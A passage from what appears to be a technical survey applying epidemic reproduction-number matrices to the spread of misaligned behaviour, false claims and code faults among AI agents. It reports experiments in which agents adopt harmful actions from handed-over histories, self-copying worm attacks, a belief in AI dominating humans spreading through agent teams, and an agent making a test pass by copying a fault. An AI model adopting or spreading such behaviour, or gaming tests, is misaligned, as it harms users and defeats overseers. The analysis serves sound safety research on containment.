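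If no agent verifies in advance, s_i⁰ is one and ω_i drops out of K. How long agents remember a correction then doesn't affect whether the claim can take off, although it does affect how far the claim later spreads.

The entry of 0.28 is also too high if i and j are single agents. The formula treats the 1.5 exposures as separate chances to convert agent i, but a second message cannot convert agent i while it is already considering the claim or repeating it. The chance that agent j exposes a susceptible agent i at least once before j stops is about 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Following agent i through all its states, with the same correction rate for both agents, gives about 0.12 adoptions. The gap arises because the equations treat the states of sender and receiver as independent, which Niu and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. The approximation is good when each link carries few messages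 during an infectious spell, or when a row of K stands for a large group, but K overstates the spread in a small team whose members message each other constantly.

### An unsafe plan: the matrix of Wu and colleagues

The matrix that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026 has model families as its types. Let λ_ab be the rate at which one carrier of family a hands something to sessions of family b, such as a message, a file or an unfinished task. Let q_ab be the probability that the recipient takes up the behaviour, and γ_a the rate at which carriers of family a stop being carriers. New carriers then appear at the rate λ_ab q_ab for every carrier of family a. These products make up F, the rates γ_a make up V, and FV⁻¹ has the entries

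K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × (mean of q_ab)

The ratio λ_ab/γ_a is the expected number of handovers while the carrier lasts. With a single family, the formula reduces to R0 = dq, where d is that number of handovers. This has the same structure as the matrix for false claims. The handover rate corresponds to T_ij, and q combines the chance of being susceptible with the chance of adopting.

The rate γ_a is the total rate at which sessions stop, whatever the cause. If carriers correct themselves at a rate of 0.5 per hour and a monitor resets them at 1.5 per hour, γ_a is 2 per hour and a carrier lasts half an hour on average. K would be the same if the two rates were swapped, so a low R0 may result from frequent resets by the monitor rather than from agents correcting themselves.

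The formula contains the mean of q because the chance of adoption depends on what the recipient gets. Wu and colleagues describe each handover by a "dose", which records how much of the earlier history is left, where it breaks off, and whether it includes a complete harmful action. Averaging over doses is reliable only if the dose an agent receives doesn't affect the dose it passes on. Suppose each carrier makes four handovers, and recipients adopt a complete plan with probability 0.5 and a fragment with probability 0.05. If half of all handovers are complete plans and half are fragments, whatever the carrier received, R0 is 4 × 0.275 = 1.1. If agents instead pass on the same kind of dose they received, each carrier of a complete plan produces an average of 2 new carriers and each carrier of a fragment produces 0.2, so R0 is the larger value, 2. In that case, the analyst has to treat the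 two kinds of carrier as separate types.

Wu and colleagues have not measured λ, γ, K or R0, which they write all "require instrumented cluster experiments". Their audit of agent set-ups found routes that sessions could use, but did not measure how often sessions use them. Their test of handed-over task histories bears on q, but they counted only harmful actions that the recipient carried out, whereas q also includes sessions that only propose one. The harmless runs in that test cannot be counted as recoveries, because they include failed attempts and time-outs.

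If q were nonetheless between 40 and 95%, as in that test, a carrier would need only 1.05 to 2.5 handovers in its lifetime for R0 to reach one. A busy agent might make that many in minutes, or a monitor might stop it after the first. Whether a real system is above the threshold therefore depends largely on λ/γ, for which there is no estimate.

### Where the epidemiological terms fit loosely

For AI agents, *exposed* means something different than in the standard disease models, where an exposed person is already infected and will usually become infectious after a delay. An exposed agent has only read something and can still reject it, so the model of false claims needs a rate of rejection.

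Niu and colleagues' definition of *infectious* includes an agent that relies on a false claim in its own work but tells no other agent, and so converts none. The exposure rates therefore have to be averages over both carriers that pass the claim on and those that don't.

*Contact* can mean that one agent can read another's output, does read it, or relies on it. Wu and colleagues count a contact only when a session imports the other agent's output. *Critical Mass*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Jenkins, defines a basic reproduction number for corrupted behaviour that spreads through networks of trust between agents. Two groups using these different definitions could produce quite different matrices for the same system. Their R0 values would agree only if each group adjusted the adoption probability to match its definition of contact, since an agent adopts more of what it trusts than of what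 it can merely open.

The *generation interval* is the time from an agent's infection to the infections it causes. For a disease it depends largely on the body, but for AI agents it may depend on the software that schedules their turns. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a median interval of 10 time steps for every model in its simulations and attributes this mainly to the schedule of turns. The schedule can also change R0, depending on how agents recover. Suppose agents take turns twice as often, which doubles λ. If they recover by correcting themselves during their turns, γ also doubles and K stays the same. If they recover only when a person inspects the logs once a day, γ stays the same and every entry of K doubles.

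### A matrix with ones on its diagonal

Liu Zewen's *Contagion Networks* studies agents that judge each other's answers. Each agent has weights that determine how often it uses each of five strategies, such as working step by step, and other agents' verdicts shift these weights. Liu lets one agent evaluate another for 20 rounds, then divides the size of the resulting change in weights by the size of the original weights. These coefficients are the off-diagonal entries of a matrix Γ (unrelated to the Γ of Niu and colleagues). Liu sets every diagonal entry to one to represent that an agent fully retains its own preferences.

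Write G for the off-diagonal part, so that Γ = I + G. Adding the identity matrix to a matrix adds one to each of its eigenvalues, and G has no negative entries, so

ρ(Γ) = 1 + ρ(G)

ρ(Γ) can never be below one. If influence runs only one way, ρ(G) is zero and ρ(Γ) is exactly one. If two agents influence each other with coefficients of just 0.01, ρ(Γ) is 1.01, which would count as a cascade under the paper's theorem. The test therefore cannot distinguish systems in which a preference dies out from systems in which it spreads.

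The trouble comes from counting persistence as reproduction. A diagonal entry of a next-generation matrix is the number of *other* agents of the same type that a carrier converts. How long the carrier itself lasts belongs in V. Suppose that in each period an agent loses a share g of the influence it has absorbed. One period then multiplies the current influences by (1 − g)I + G, so they grow when ρ(G) is greater than g. The next-generation matrix is G/g, and its spectral radius has the usual threshold of one. Putting ones on the diagonal of Γ amounts to setting g to zero, and if agents never forget, any feedback leads to growth.

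Liu calls the criterion "nearly tautological" for fully connected groups and uses two other measures. For agents in a chain, Liu multiplies the coefficients along the chain. In one run the coefficients were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191, which multiply to 0.0055. The third step leads back to the first agent, so the chain is a ring. Its growth factor per step is the cube root of the product, about 0.18, and by this measure the preference fades quickly.

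For future work, Liu recommends the spectral radius of G = Γ − I. It is 0.391 for three fully connected agents that run on the same model, 0.296 for three from different model families, and 0.002 for the chain. All three values are below the new threshold of one, so the division into suppression and cascade disappears, although Liu writes that it survives the change. The values equal R0 only if absorbed influence lasts a single period, so that g is one. If agents lost only 30% of it per period, R0 would be 1.30 for the same-model group and 0.99 for the mixed group. Liu did not measure this loss, so we cannot tell from the matrix whether either group is above or below the threshold.

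Another weakness of the coefficients is that they measure how far an agent's weights moved, not whether they moved towards the evaluator's preference. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, ρ(Γ) was still about 1.19.

### Behaviour that starts without a carrier

All these matrices describe how carriers spread a behaviour to other agents. Agents can also develop a behaviour without exposure to a carrier, and then the carrier-free state is no longer an equilibrium, because a population with no carriers soon has some. Strictly speaking, that state therefore can't be called stable or unstable.

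A model with one type shows what takes its place. Measure time in average carrier lifetimes, and let x be the share of agents that are carriers and ε the rate at which a susceptible agent originates the behaviour. Recovered agents are susceptible again. Then

x′ = (R0·x + ε)(1 − x) − x

With no carriers, x′ equals ε, so x rises. While carriers are rare and R0 is below one, x settles near ε/(1 − R0). This is the seeding rate, ε, times the expected number of cases per seed, 1/(1 − R0), which is ten when R0 = 0.9.

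The full equation gives these long-run shares of carriers:

| R0 | No origination | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 33.5% | 34.6% |

If no agent originates the behaviour, the share of agents carrying it stays at zero until R0 exceeds 1, then climbs. Origination makes the share rise smoothly through R0 = 1, and more frequent origination spreads the transition over a wider range of R0. At R0 = 1 the share is roughly the square root of the origination rate ε, so making origination a hundred times rarer cuts the number of carriers only about tenfold. Origination has little effect on the share when R0 is well above 1.

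The share of carriers is therefore a poor guide to R0. It is 0.9% when R0 is 0.9 and ε is 0.001, and about 1% when agents never influence each other and ε is 0.01. Closing the channels between agents would remove about nine tenths of the cases in the first system and none in the second. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to trace which carriers received the behaviour from other agents.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* has a place for both processes. It models the rate of unsupported claims in each agent's output as

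H(t+1) = P·H(t) + ε(t)

where P is a matrix of influence between agents (not the P of Niu and colleagues) and ε(t) includes newly generated errors. Its author, Saeid Jamshidi, reports that in a ring of six agents the number called R0 was 0.86, yet the error rate after five rounds was 1.18 times its initial level. Fresh errors could explain this, since they can raise the total even while the errors already present are fading.

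Another possible explanation is that Jamshidi's R0 is the sum of all entries of P divided by the number of agents, not the spectral radius. Applied to the mosquito-borne disease described earlier, this formula gives 2.1, although the true growth factor is 0.89. It can also give too low a value when a few agents both send and receive most of the influence, so a value of 0.86 does not by itself show that the ring is below the threshold.

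### Releases, broadcasts and retraining

A release or broadcast that gives many agents a behaviour at once is outside forcing. In the equation for the next generation it is an added term, like origination but concentrated at one moment:

x(n+1) = K·x(n) + s(n) + u(n)

Here s(n) stands for agents that originate the behaviour and u(n) for agents that get it from the release. If a release turns 1,000 agents into carriers and R0 is 0.5, there will be about 2,000 cases in total before the behaviour fades. An analyst who treated the release as a carrier with 1,000 offspring would put a very large entry into K and predict runaway spread. That prediction would be wrong because none of the 1,000 agents can cause another release.

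An event that spreads the behaviour counts towards K if having more carriers would make such events more frequent, regardless of how many sessions it reaches. For example, if a carrier writes the behaviour into a shared file that 500 sessions read, every session that adopts it is the carrier's offspring and belongs in K. An operator's faulty prompt does not count, because having more carriers would not lead to more faulty prompts.

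A release can move from one side to the other when developers train new models on what agents or people produce. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse this loop for errors that circulate among people who get part of their information from an AI system. If e is the average error in society and q the error in the AI's output, their equations for the averages in the long run are:

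e(t+1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α·e(t) + μ·q(t)]

q(t+1) = γ·q(t) + (1 − γ)·e(t)

Here, μ is the share of information that comes from the AI, α is the amplification of errors as people repeat them, and δ is the share that verification or forgetting removes. In the second equation, 1 − γ is the share of social content in the retraining data.

Suppose that α is 1.3, μ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. If the AI never retrains, q is a fixed outside input. Existing errors among people are multiplied by 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.819 each period while the AI keeps adding new ones, so e levels off at about 1.5 times q. Once the AI retrains on social content, it learns from a society whose errors are larger than its own. Its output gets worse, which raises society's errors in turn, and both grow without limit in this model. This growth occurs when (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] > 1, and here the left side is 1.089. The share γ affects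 only how fast the errors grow.

The same reasoning applies to misaligned behaviour, although Bos and Bosi track the size of errors rather than the number of carriers. A model release is external forcing over a week. But if carriers' transcripts enter the training data for the next model over several years, its release is partly a product of those carriers, and the matrix needs a type for models.

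In Wang's model, contamination passes from models to data and from data to models, but not directly between models or between data. The diagonal entries of the matrix are therefore zero, and R0 is the square root of the product of the other two entries. In the baseline scenario, one contaminated model leads through the data to about 6.9 others, so R0 is 2.62. Across the three scenarios, R0 ranges from 1.10 to 6.63. Wang derived the rates from rough public figures, such as the share of web text written by AI, and presents them as illustrations.

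## How the shape of the communication network moves the threshold

In the matrix for false claims, every agent is its own type, so K contains the communication graph, the directed network showing which agents can receive something from which others. If the agents are otherwise alike, the graph determines how easily a behaviour starts to spread.

### The largest eigenvalue of the graph

Let A_ij be 1 if agent i can receive something from agent j, and 0 otherwise. A carrier passes the behaviour along each outgoing link at the rate β, which already includes the recipient's chance of adopting it, and stops being a carrier at the rate δ. Agents that stop can adopt the behaviour again. If x_i is the chance that agent i is a carrier, then

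x_i′ = β(1 − x_i) Σ_j A_ij x_j − δx_i

Linearising as before gives F = βA and V equal to δ times the identity matrix, so K = (β/δ)A. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the spectral radius of K is (β/δ)λ₁, and the behaviour spreads when

β/δ > 1/λ₁

The ratio β/δ is the expected number of transmissions along one link while the sender remains a carrier. The network enters only through λ₁.

The condition comes from research on computer viruses. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues derived it in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), after publishing a first version in 2003. In their simulations on six networks, which started with every node infected, infections died out when (β/δ)λ₁ was below one and persisted when it was above one. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij proved the condition in *Virus Spread in Networks* (2009) for a continuous-time model that makes a single approximation. Prakash,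 Chakrabarti and colleagues later found that the threshold depends on the same eigenvalue in more than 25 standard models of spread.

### Ring, star and complete graph

Three networks of 101 agents, with links that work in both directions, show how much the shape matters:

| Network | Links | λ₁ | Spreads when β/δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 101 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Star | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Complete graph | 5,050 | 100 | 0.01 |

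In the ring, every agent has two neighbours, so multiplying an even mix of carriers by A doubles it. In the complete graph, every agent has 100 neighbours, so the factor is 100. In the star, suppose the hub has weight h and each of the 100 outer agents has weight m. Multiplying by A changes the hub's weight to 100m and each outer agent's weight to h. Both weights are multiplied by the same factor λ if 100m = λh and h = λm, so λ² = 100 and λ₁ = 10.

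The star has one link fewer than the ring, yet its threshold is five times lower. If β/δ is 0.12, a hub that carries the behaviour converts 12 outer agents on average, and each of them passes it back an average of 0.12 times, for a total of 1.44 transmissions to the hub. The number of carriers therefore grows by a factor of 1.44 every two generations, or 1.2 per generation. The hub lowers the threshold because it both sends to many agents and receives from many. If the outer agents read the hub's messages but the hub did not read theirs, λ₁ would be zero.

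The average number of links per agent can therefore give a threshold that is far too high. One network that Chakrabarti and colleagues used records the connections between 11,461 large sections of the internet. Each section has 5.7 links on average, which would put the threshold at 0.175 if every section had the same number. But λ₁ is 75.2, so the threshold is about 0.013. In their random network of 256 nodes, which has no large hubs, the average of 7.7 is close to the λ₁ of 8.7.

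### Infections that bounce straight back

The equation for x_i, like the ones for false claims, treats neighbouring agents as independent. But an agent is more likely to be a carrier if its neighbour is one, since either may have converted the other. Van Mieghem and colleagues show that the equation therefore always overestimates the spread.

The error is easiest to see with two agents that message only each other. Here λ₁ is 1. If β/δ is 1.2, the pair is above the threshold, and according to the equation each agent settles at being a carrier one sixth of the time, indefinitely. But a behaviour that starts in one agent lasts on average only 1.6 carrier lifetimes before both have stopped. After one agent converts the other, it is often still a carrier when the other sends the behaviour back, so the return has no effect. K still includes these returns as new carriers.

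Because the error always goes in this direction, a (β/δ)λ₁ below one is reliable evidence that the behaviour will fade in the model, but a value slightly above one is weak evidence that it will last. Van Mieghem and colleagues found the largest errors near the threshold, and expect the approximation to be worst in networks such as a line, where no agent has many neighbours. For a very long ring, physicists studying the same process put the true threshold at β/δ of about 1.65, more than three times the 0.5 in the table.

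The non-backtracking matrix, B, leaves out the immediate returns. It has a row and a column for each direction of each link, instead of one for each agent. The entry for going from link i→j to link j→k is 1 if k is a different agent from i, and 0 if k is i. If a carrier passes the behaviour along each link at most once, with probability q, transmissions multiply by qρ(B) per generation, and the threshold is q = 1/ρ(B).

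For the complete graph of 101 agents, ρ(B) is 99, close to λ₁. For the ring it is 1, so the behaviour cannot sustain itself unless it crosses every link. For the star it is zero, because a path that never turns back can go at most from one outer agent through the hub to another.

So one matrix gives the star a threshold of 0.1, and the other gives it none. B is right if agents become permanently immune, because the hub can then be a carrier only once. If agents can adopt the behaviour again, the hub may recover while dozens of the agents it converted are still carriers, and any of them can convert it back.

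*A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks* (2015) nevertheless proposed a non-backtracking method for infections that people can catch repeatedly, in order to prevent an "echo chamber" in which neighbours raise each other's calculated risk. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018), in *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks*, showed where this goes wrong. If k is the number of links of a node and angle brackets stand for averages, the two eigenvalues in large random networks with hubs are approximately

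λ₁ ≈ the larger of √k_max and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

ρ(B) ≈ ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1

The term √k_max comes from the star that the biggest hub forms with its neighbours. In networks where that term is the larger one, λ₁ keeps growing with network size while ρ(B) levels off. In simulations, the threshold kept falling as networks grew, as λ₁ predicts. When Castellano and Pastor-Satorras changed the rules so that a node could not immediately reinfect its source, the infection no longer persisted at any transmission rate. But on about a hundred real networks, the two eigenvalues were mostly close and predicted the threshold about equally well.

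Other methods fall between these two extremes. In *Space-time message passing for endemic diseases*, Mann and Dobson (2026) calculate exactly what happens in a small neighbourhood around each link, including returns, and represent the rest of the network by averages. Larger neighbourhoods give more accurate thresholds, but the number of states soon becomes too large to calculate. Removing immediate returns also leaves the echo from longer loops. *Recurrent Dynamic Message Passing with Loops for Epidemics on Networks* (2023) points out that the same echo arises in triangles, and in a team where everyone can message everyone, any three agents form a triangle.

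For AI agents, the choice of matrix depends on how long a correction lasts. If an operator wipes a coordinator's context after an incident but leaves its workers running, the workers can convert it again, and λ₁ predicts the threshold better. If the coordinator keeps a note of the correction for longer than its workers remain carriers, they cannot convert it again, and ρ(B) predicts the threshold better. In a network that depends on a single hub, how long agents remember a correction can therefore affect the threshold, contrary to the result of Niu and colleagues.

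### Faults in software that agents write together

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies the non-backtracking approach to faults that pass between pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. In Russo's invented example, one agent's change wrongly leaves the last day out of a billing period. A second agent's test then fails, and the agent makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own code too. The second change now carries the fault, so undoing the first change is no longer enough to remove it. Each change can acquire a given fault only once, so it makes sense to exclude transmission back to the change the fault came from.

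Russo does not compute B for each repository but uses the average it would have in a large random network with the same numbers of links. A fault that follows a random link is more likely to arrive at a change with many links, in proportion to their number k, and then finds k − 1 links leading onward. The average number of onward links is

κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

and the fault sustains itself when q is above 1/κ. Rozan and colleagues obtain the same factor from a next-generation matrix with one type for each number of links.

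Squaring the number of links gives hubs a great deal of weight. Ten changes in a ring have two links each, so κ is 1. If one large change shares a file with each of the nine others, the average falls to 1.8 links but κ rises to 4, which gives a threshold of 25%. This threshold applies to a large random network in which one change in ten has nine links and the rest have one. The ten changes alone form a star, where a fault can travel at most two links.

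Across 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 public repositories, a change had about 2.6 links on average, but κ for the pooled data was 107.6. Thirteen repositories had thresholds below 5%, and they contained 42.5% of all the changes.

These figures describe opportunities for spread, and nobody knows q, the chance that a fault crosses a link. Russo tried to measure it by replaying twenty pairs of past changes with a planted fault, but none of the trials was usable. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 96% of the overlap was in documentation and in files that control automated testing, which may pass on few faults. The links accumulated over seven months, and no repository had more than 139 changes open at once. A fault that passes on when a change merges also cannot reach a change that has already closed.

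A single κ can also hide a group in which faults spread. In one of Russo's examples, a tenth of the changes form a randomly linked core in which each has three links, and the rest form isolated pairs. A fault in the core has two onward links at each step and can spread widely once q exceeds one half. Yet κ for the whole collection is only 0.5, which suggests that no fault could sustain itself. The largest eigenvalue of B for the actual network is 2, so computing it would have revealed the core.

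### When added links add no risk

Whether more links mean more spread depends on how much agents communicate in total. Niu and colleagues compare two cases. Let q now be the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, the same for all agents.

If every link carries a fixed number of exposures, τ, during a carrier's lifetime, then K = qτA and R0 = qτλ₁. Adding a link can't lower R0, because raising an entry of a matrix without negative entries can't lower its spectral radius. In simulations with 32 agents, q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, increasing the number of neighbours per agent from 16 to 30 raised R0 from 0.64 to 1.20. The share of runs in which at least seven agents took up the claim rose from 4.6% to 19.6%.

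In the other case, every carrier makes a fixed total of b exposures in its lifetime, divided equally among its recipients. If agent j has d_j recipients, column j of K contains d_j entries of qb/d_j and zeros elsewhere. Then R0 = qb for every network in which each agent has at least one recipient.

The proof uses only the fact that every column of K sums to qb. Applying K to any mix of carriers therefore multiplies their total number by qb. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, some mix v satisfies Kv = ρ(K)v, so applying K to v also multiplies its total by ρ(K). Hence ρ(K) = qb, regardless of which agents are linked.

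An agent that posts to a channel read by the whole team is close to the fixed-exposure case, because it can reach more readers without writing more. An agent that writes a separate message to each colleague, with a limit on how much it can write, is closer to the fixed-budget case. A limit on reading has a similar effect. If every agent takes in b exposures however many sources it has, each row of K sums to qb instead of each column, and R0 is again qb.

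The theorem concerns only the threshold. With b = 1.8 and q = 2/3, R0 was 1.2 at every density that Niu and colleagues simulated, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%.

The result also depends on all agents being equally easy to convert. Suppose there are 10 coordinators that adopt a claim with probability 0.9 and 100 workers that adopt it with probability 0.1, and every carrier makes four exposures. If everyone writes to everyone, most messages reach workers and R0 is about 0.68. If workers write only to coordinators and coordinators only to workers, a worker converts 3.6 coordinators and a coordinator converts 0.4 workers, so R0 is √(3.6 × 0.4) = 1.2. The second design has far fewer links and the same amount of communication, but its R0 is higher because workers send all their messages to the agents that are easiest to convince.

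### One-way pipelines

Many agent systems are pipelines. One agent plans, the next writes code, another tests it, and none of them reads anything from a later agent. If we number the agents in order, all entries of K on and above the diagonal are zero, so every eigenvalue of K is zero. A pipeline therefore has R0 = 0, however readily its agents adopt a behaviour.

R0 is zero for a pipeline because the pipeline must end. R0 describes growth over an unlimited number of generations, and a pipeline of ten agents has only nine steps. Even so, if every agent adopts whatever it receives, a carrier at the top converts all nine agents below it.

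The contrast is greater when the pipeline branches. If each agent instructs three others, over five levels below the top, there are 364 agents in all. If each recipient adopts the behaviour with probability 0.9, the expected number of carriers grows by a factor of 2.7 at each level. One carrier at the top then leads to an expected 227 carriers, including itself, even though R0 is still zero. The same carrier at the bottom would affect no other agents. Removing all feedback links to lower R0 would therefore stop the behaviour from circulating, but would not limit its spread from a corrupted agent at the top.

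### Large bursts below the threshold

Feedback doesn't have to be absent for this to happen. Suppose planners instruct many workers but read nothing that workers produce, and agents of each kind also exchange messages among themselves:

| New carriers caused | by one planner | by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workers | 10 | 0.5 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. If that were the growth factor from the start, one carrier would lead to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, itself included. Starting from one planner, the expected numbers are instead:

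| Generation | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 7.63 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.13 | 3.16 |

The growth factor approaches 0.5 only after the burst. The planner's column of (I − K)⁻¹ contains 2 and 40, so a single planner leads to 42 cases on average. The 2 are planners, including the first. Each of them converts 10 workers, and each of those 20 workers leads to 2 cases, counting itself, which gives the other 40.

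A worker that starts the behaviour leads to only 2 cases. If workers greatly outnumber planners, nearly all incidents will start with workers and stay small. A long record of these incidents would contain almost no information about what happens when a planner is the source, yet an operator could reasonably conclude from it that the system is safe.

Matrices that allow such bursts are usually non-normal, which means that multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives a different result depending on the order. If a non-normal matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, they are not all at right angles to each other. Lowering the entry for workers converting workers to 0.4 makes the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4. The eigenvector for 0.5 is then a mix of 1 planner and 100 workers, and the eigenvector for 0.4 is workers alone. A single planner equals the first mix minus 100 workers. After one generation,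 the 100 workers in the mix have become 50 and the 100 subtracted workers have become 40, which leaves 10 workers. Both parts shrink from the start, but at different rates, so their workers no longer cancel.

A symmetric K is normal, which limits how large a burst can be. With N agents, the expected number of carriers n generations after one seed is at most √N × ρ(K)ⁿ. This limit still allows large bursts. In the star of 101 agents with β/δ at 0.08, ρ(K) is 0.8, yet a seed at the hub on average converts 8 agents in the first generation and leads to 25 cases in all. A fixed communication budget gives a stricter limit. When qb is below one, no seed can lead to more than 1/(1 − qb) cases on average, because no column of K sums to more than qb.

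### What to report beside the spectral radius

For the planners and workers, a few more figures would have revealed the danger:

| Figure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(K) | 0.5 | Growth factor per generation in the long run |
| Largest column sum of K | 10.5 | Most new carriers that one seed causes in the next generation |
| Largest column sum of (I − K)⁻¹ | 42 | Expected total from the worst seed |
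| Feedback needed to reach the threshold | 0.025 | Planners that each worker would have to convert |

If the largest column sum of K is below one, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, whatever the seed. This test is stricter than ρ(K) < 1 and rules out bursts. If a system fails it, the totals for each type show which agents need the most protection. Russo uses the same kind of sum to bound the expected number of faulty changes, adding up the powers of a matrix for links instead of agents. The sum is an upper estimate because it ignores the fact that some agents are already carriers, so it could give 40 carriers in a system with only 15 workers.

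The last figure in the table follows from the rule for loops between two types. Each type has 0.5 on the diagonal, so the threshold lies where the product of the two links equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each planner converts 10 workers, so the system reaches its threshold if each worker converts an average of 0.025 planners. This would happen if one worker in forty converted a planner, perhaps through a log file that nobody had counted as a channel. If each planner converted only 0.5 workers and the diagonal entries stayed the same, each worker would have to convert 0.5 planners, twenty times as many.

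Mathematicians describe this sensitivity with the pseudospectrum, the set of values that the eigenvalues can take when the entries of the matrix change by no more than a given amount. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (Caravelli, 2025) covers it along with the Kreiss matrix theorem, which relates the pseudospectrum to the size of the largest burst. Nobody knows agents' links and adoption probabilities exactly, so it is worth checking whether errors as large as those in the estimates could bring an eigenvalue to one. In the example, an error of 0.025 in an entry that the analyst took to be zero is enough.

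## What experiments have measured, and how to estimate the matrix

Experiments have mostly measured the adoption probability, one of the factors in each entry of K, because testing it takes only one exposed agent. As Wu and colleagues recount, *Agent Smith* showed a harmful image spreading through a simulated population of agents in 2024, and *Prompt Infection* showed something similar for text. Experiments in 2026 quantified adoption, and some also counted how many agents a carrier converted.

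### Adoption after one exposure

The 20 scenarios that Wu and colleagues call RogueHandoff-20 measure adoption alone. A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out the harmful action, so the score does not depend on what the agent wrote about its intentions. The share of runs that ended in harm was:

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful history |
|---|---|---|---|
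| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 carried out only one in five direct harmful requests, but more than half of the harmful tasks it inherited. How often a model complies with direct requests is therefore a poor guide to its adoption probability.

Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so GLM-5.3-Flash's 8 harmful runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even if an analyst knew that every carrier makes exactly two handovers, R0 could be anything from 0.38 to 1.28. For the ordinary tasks, Wu and colleagues calculate that a model with no harmful runs in 20 could still have a true rate of up to 13.9%.

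Adoption also depends on how much of its history the carrier passes on. When the researchers cut the histories to about a quarter, a half or three quarters of their length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the harm in none of 60 runs, compared with 85% of runs with complete histories. It did not resist in those 60 runs, but 22 timed out and 38 ended with the task unresolved. An estimate of the adoption probability therefore needs to use a realistic mix of complete and incomplete handovers and separate agents that reject a behaviour from agents that get stuck.

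Papadopoulos and colleagues found that spread varied widely between behaviours and between models. They tested teams of six coding agents, giving each agent 30 turns. One agent in each team started as a carrier and could only send messages. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents too. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

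A model that resists one behaviour can still adopt another. GPT-5.4 resisted the belief in AI dominance, but it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 in a separate test that used specific actions instead of beliefs. The adoption probability therefore depends on the model, the behaviour and the setting, and an analyst needs a separate K for each behaviour.

The share of a team that ends up as carriers also depends on more than the chance of adoption, because the number of contacts and the number of transmission steps affect it. In most trials the first carrier could message all five teammates directly. When it could message only one, which then had to convert the others, the behaviour spread much less. The trials do show that a behaviour can take over a small group.

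### From a success rate to a number of offspring

A success rate is the chance that one attempt to convert an agent works, so it can't exceed one. The number of offspring, or agents that a carrier converts directly, also depends on how many agents the carrier reaches. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if each contact converts the other agent with probability p, a behaviour tends to grow exponentially when carriers interact with more than 1/p agents. This is the condition R0 > 1 for a single type.

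A published R0 can depend mostly on an assumption about contacts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials of a self-copying attack on agents with five different models. The success rate was 84% for the most compliant model and 40% for the most resistant. They calculated R0, without observing it directly, by assuming that every agent has five contacts and multiplying by the success rate. This gave 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for the first model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for the second. With one contact, both values would be below one.

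The figure of 4.20 also counts conversions per round of interaction, whereas R0 counts them over a carrier's whole lifetime. Zhang and colleagues assume elsewhere that 5% of carriers recover in each round, so a carrier lasts 20 rounds on average. They compare the rates of spread and recovery on a logarithmic scale and get a second threshold figure of 21 to 32. But with the same success rate, a carrier that met five new agents in every round would convert 4.2 × 20 = 84 over its lifetime, while one that met the same five every time could convert at most five. The lifetime count therefore depends on whether contacts repeat, which the trials did not measure.

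The estimate also depends on the definition of success, which required the recipient to keep the instruction, carry out the harmful action and pass the instruction on. An agent that passes the instruction on without acting on it still spreads it. For the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, but only 40% met all three conditions. With the same five contacts, the count relevant to K would be 2.75, not 2.00.

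Niu and colleagues counted offspring directly, in groups of six agents running on Grok 4.3. The agents answered invented questions with two possible answers. Each had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The experimenters gave one agent a false answer, and its neighbours saw that answer with a stated reliability of 0.80. The researchers counted the first carrier's offspring in 36 tasks and followed 12 of those tasks until the spread ended:

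| Neighbours per agent | Offspring of the first carrier | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Final share of the other five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Offspring rose in proportion to the number of neighbours because adoption stayed at one third. Adoption was constant because the agents were instructed to prefer the more reliable source, and they did so in all 420 decisions. A reliability of 0.80 is higher than that of only two of the six private sources, those with 0.74 and 0.78, so on average one neighbour in three adopts the false answer. The number of offspring was therefore predictable before the test. The test agrees with the earlier result for a fixed exposure per link, but it does not measure how readily agents adopt a false claim without such a rule.

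### First hops and later hops

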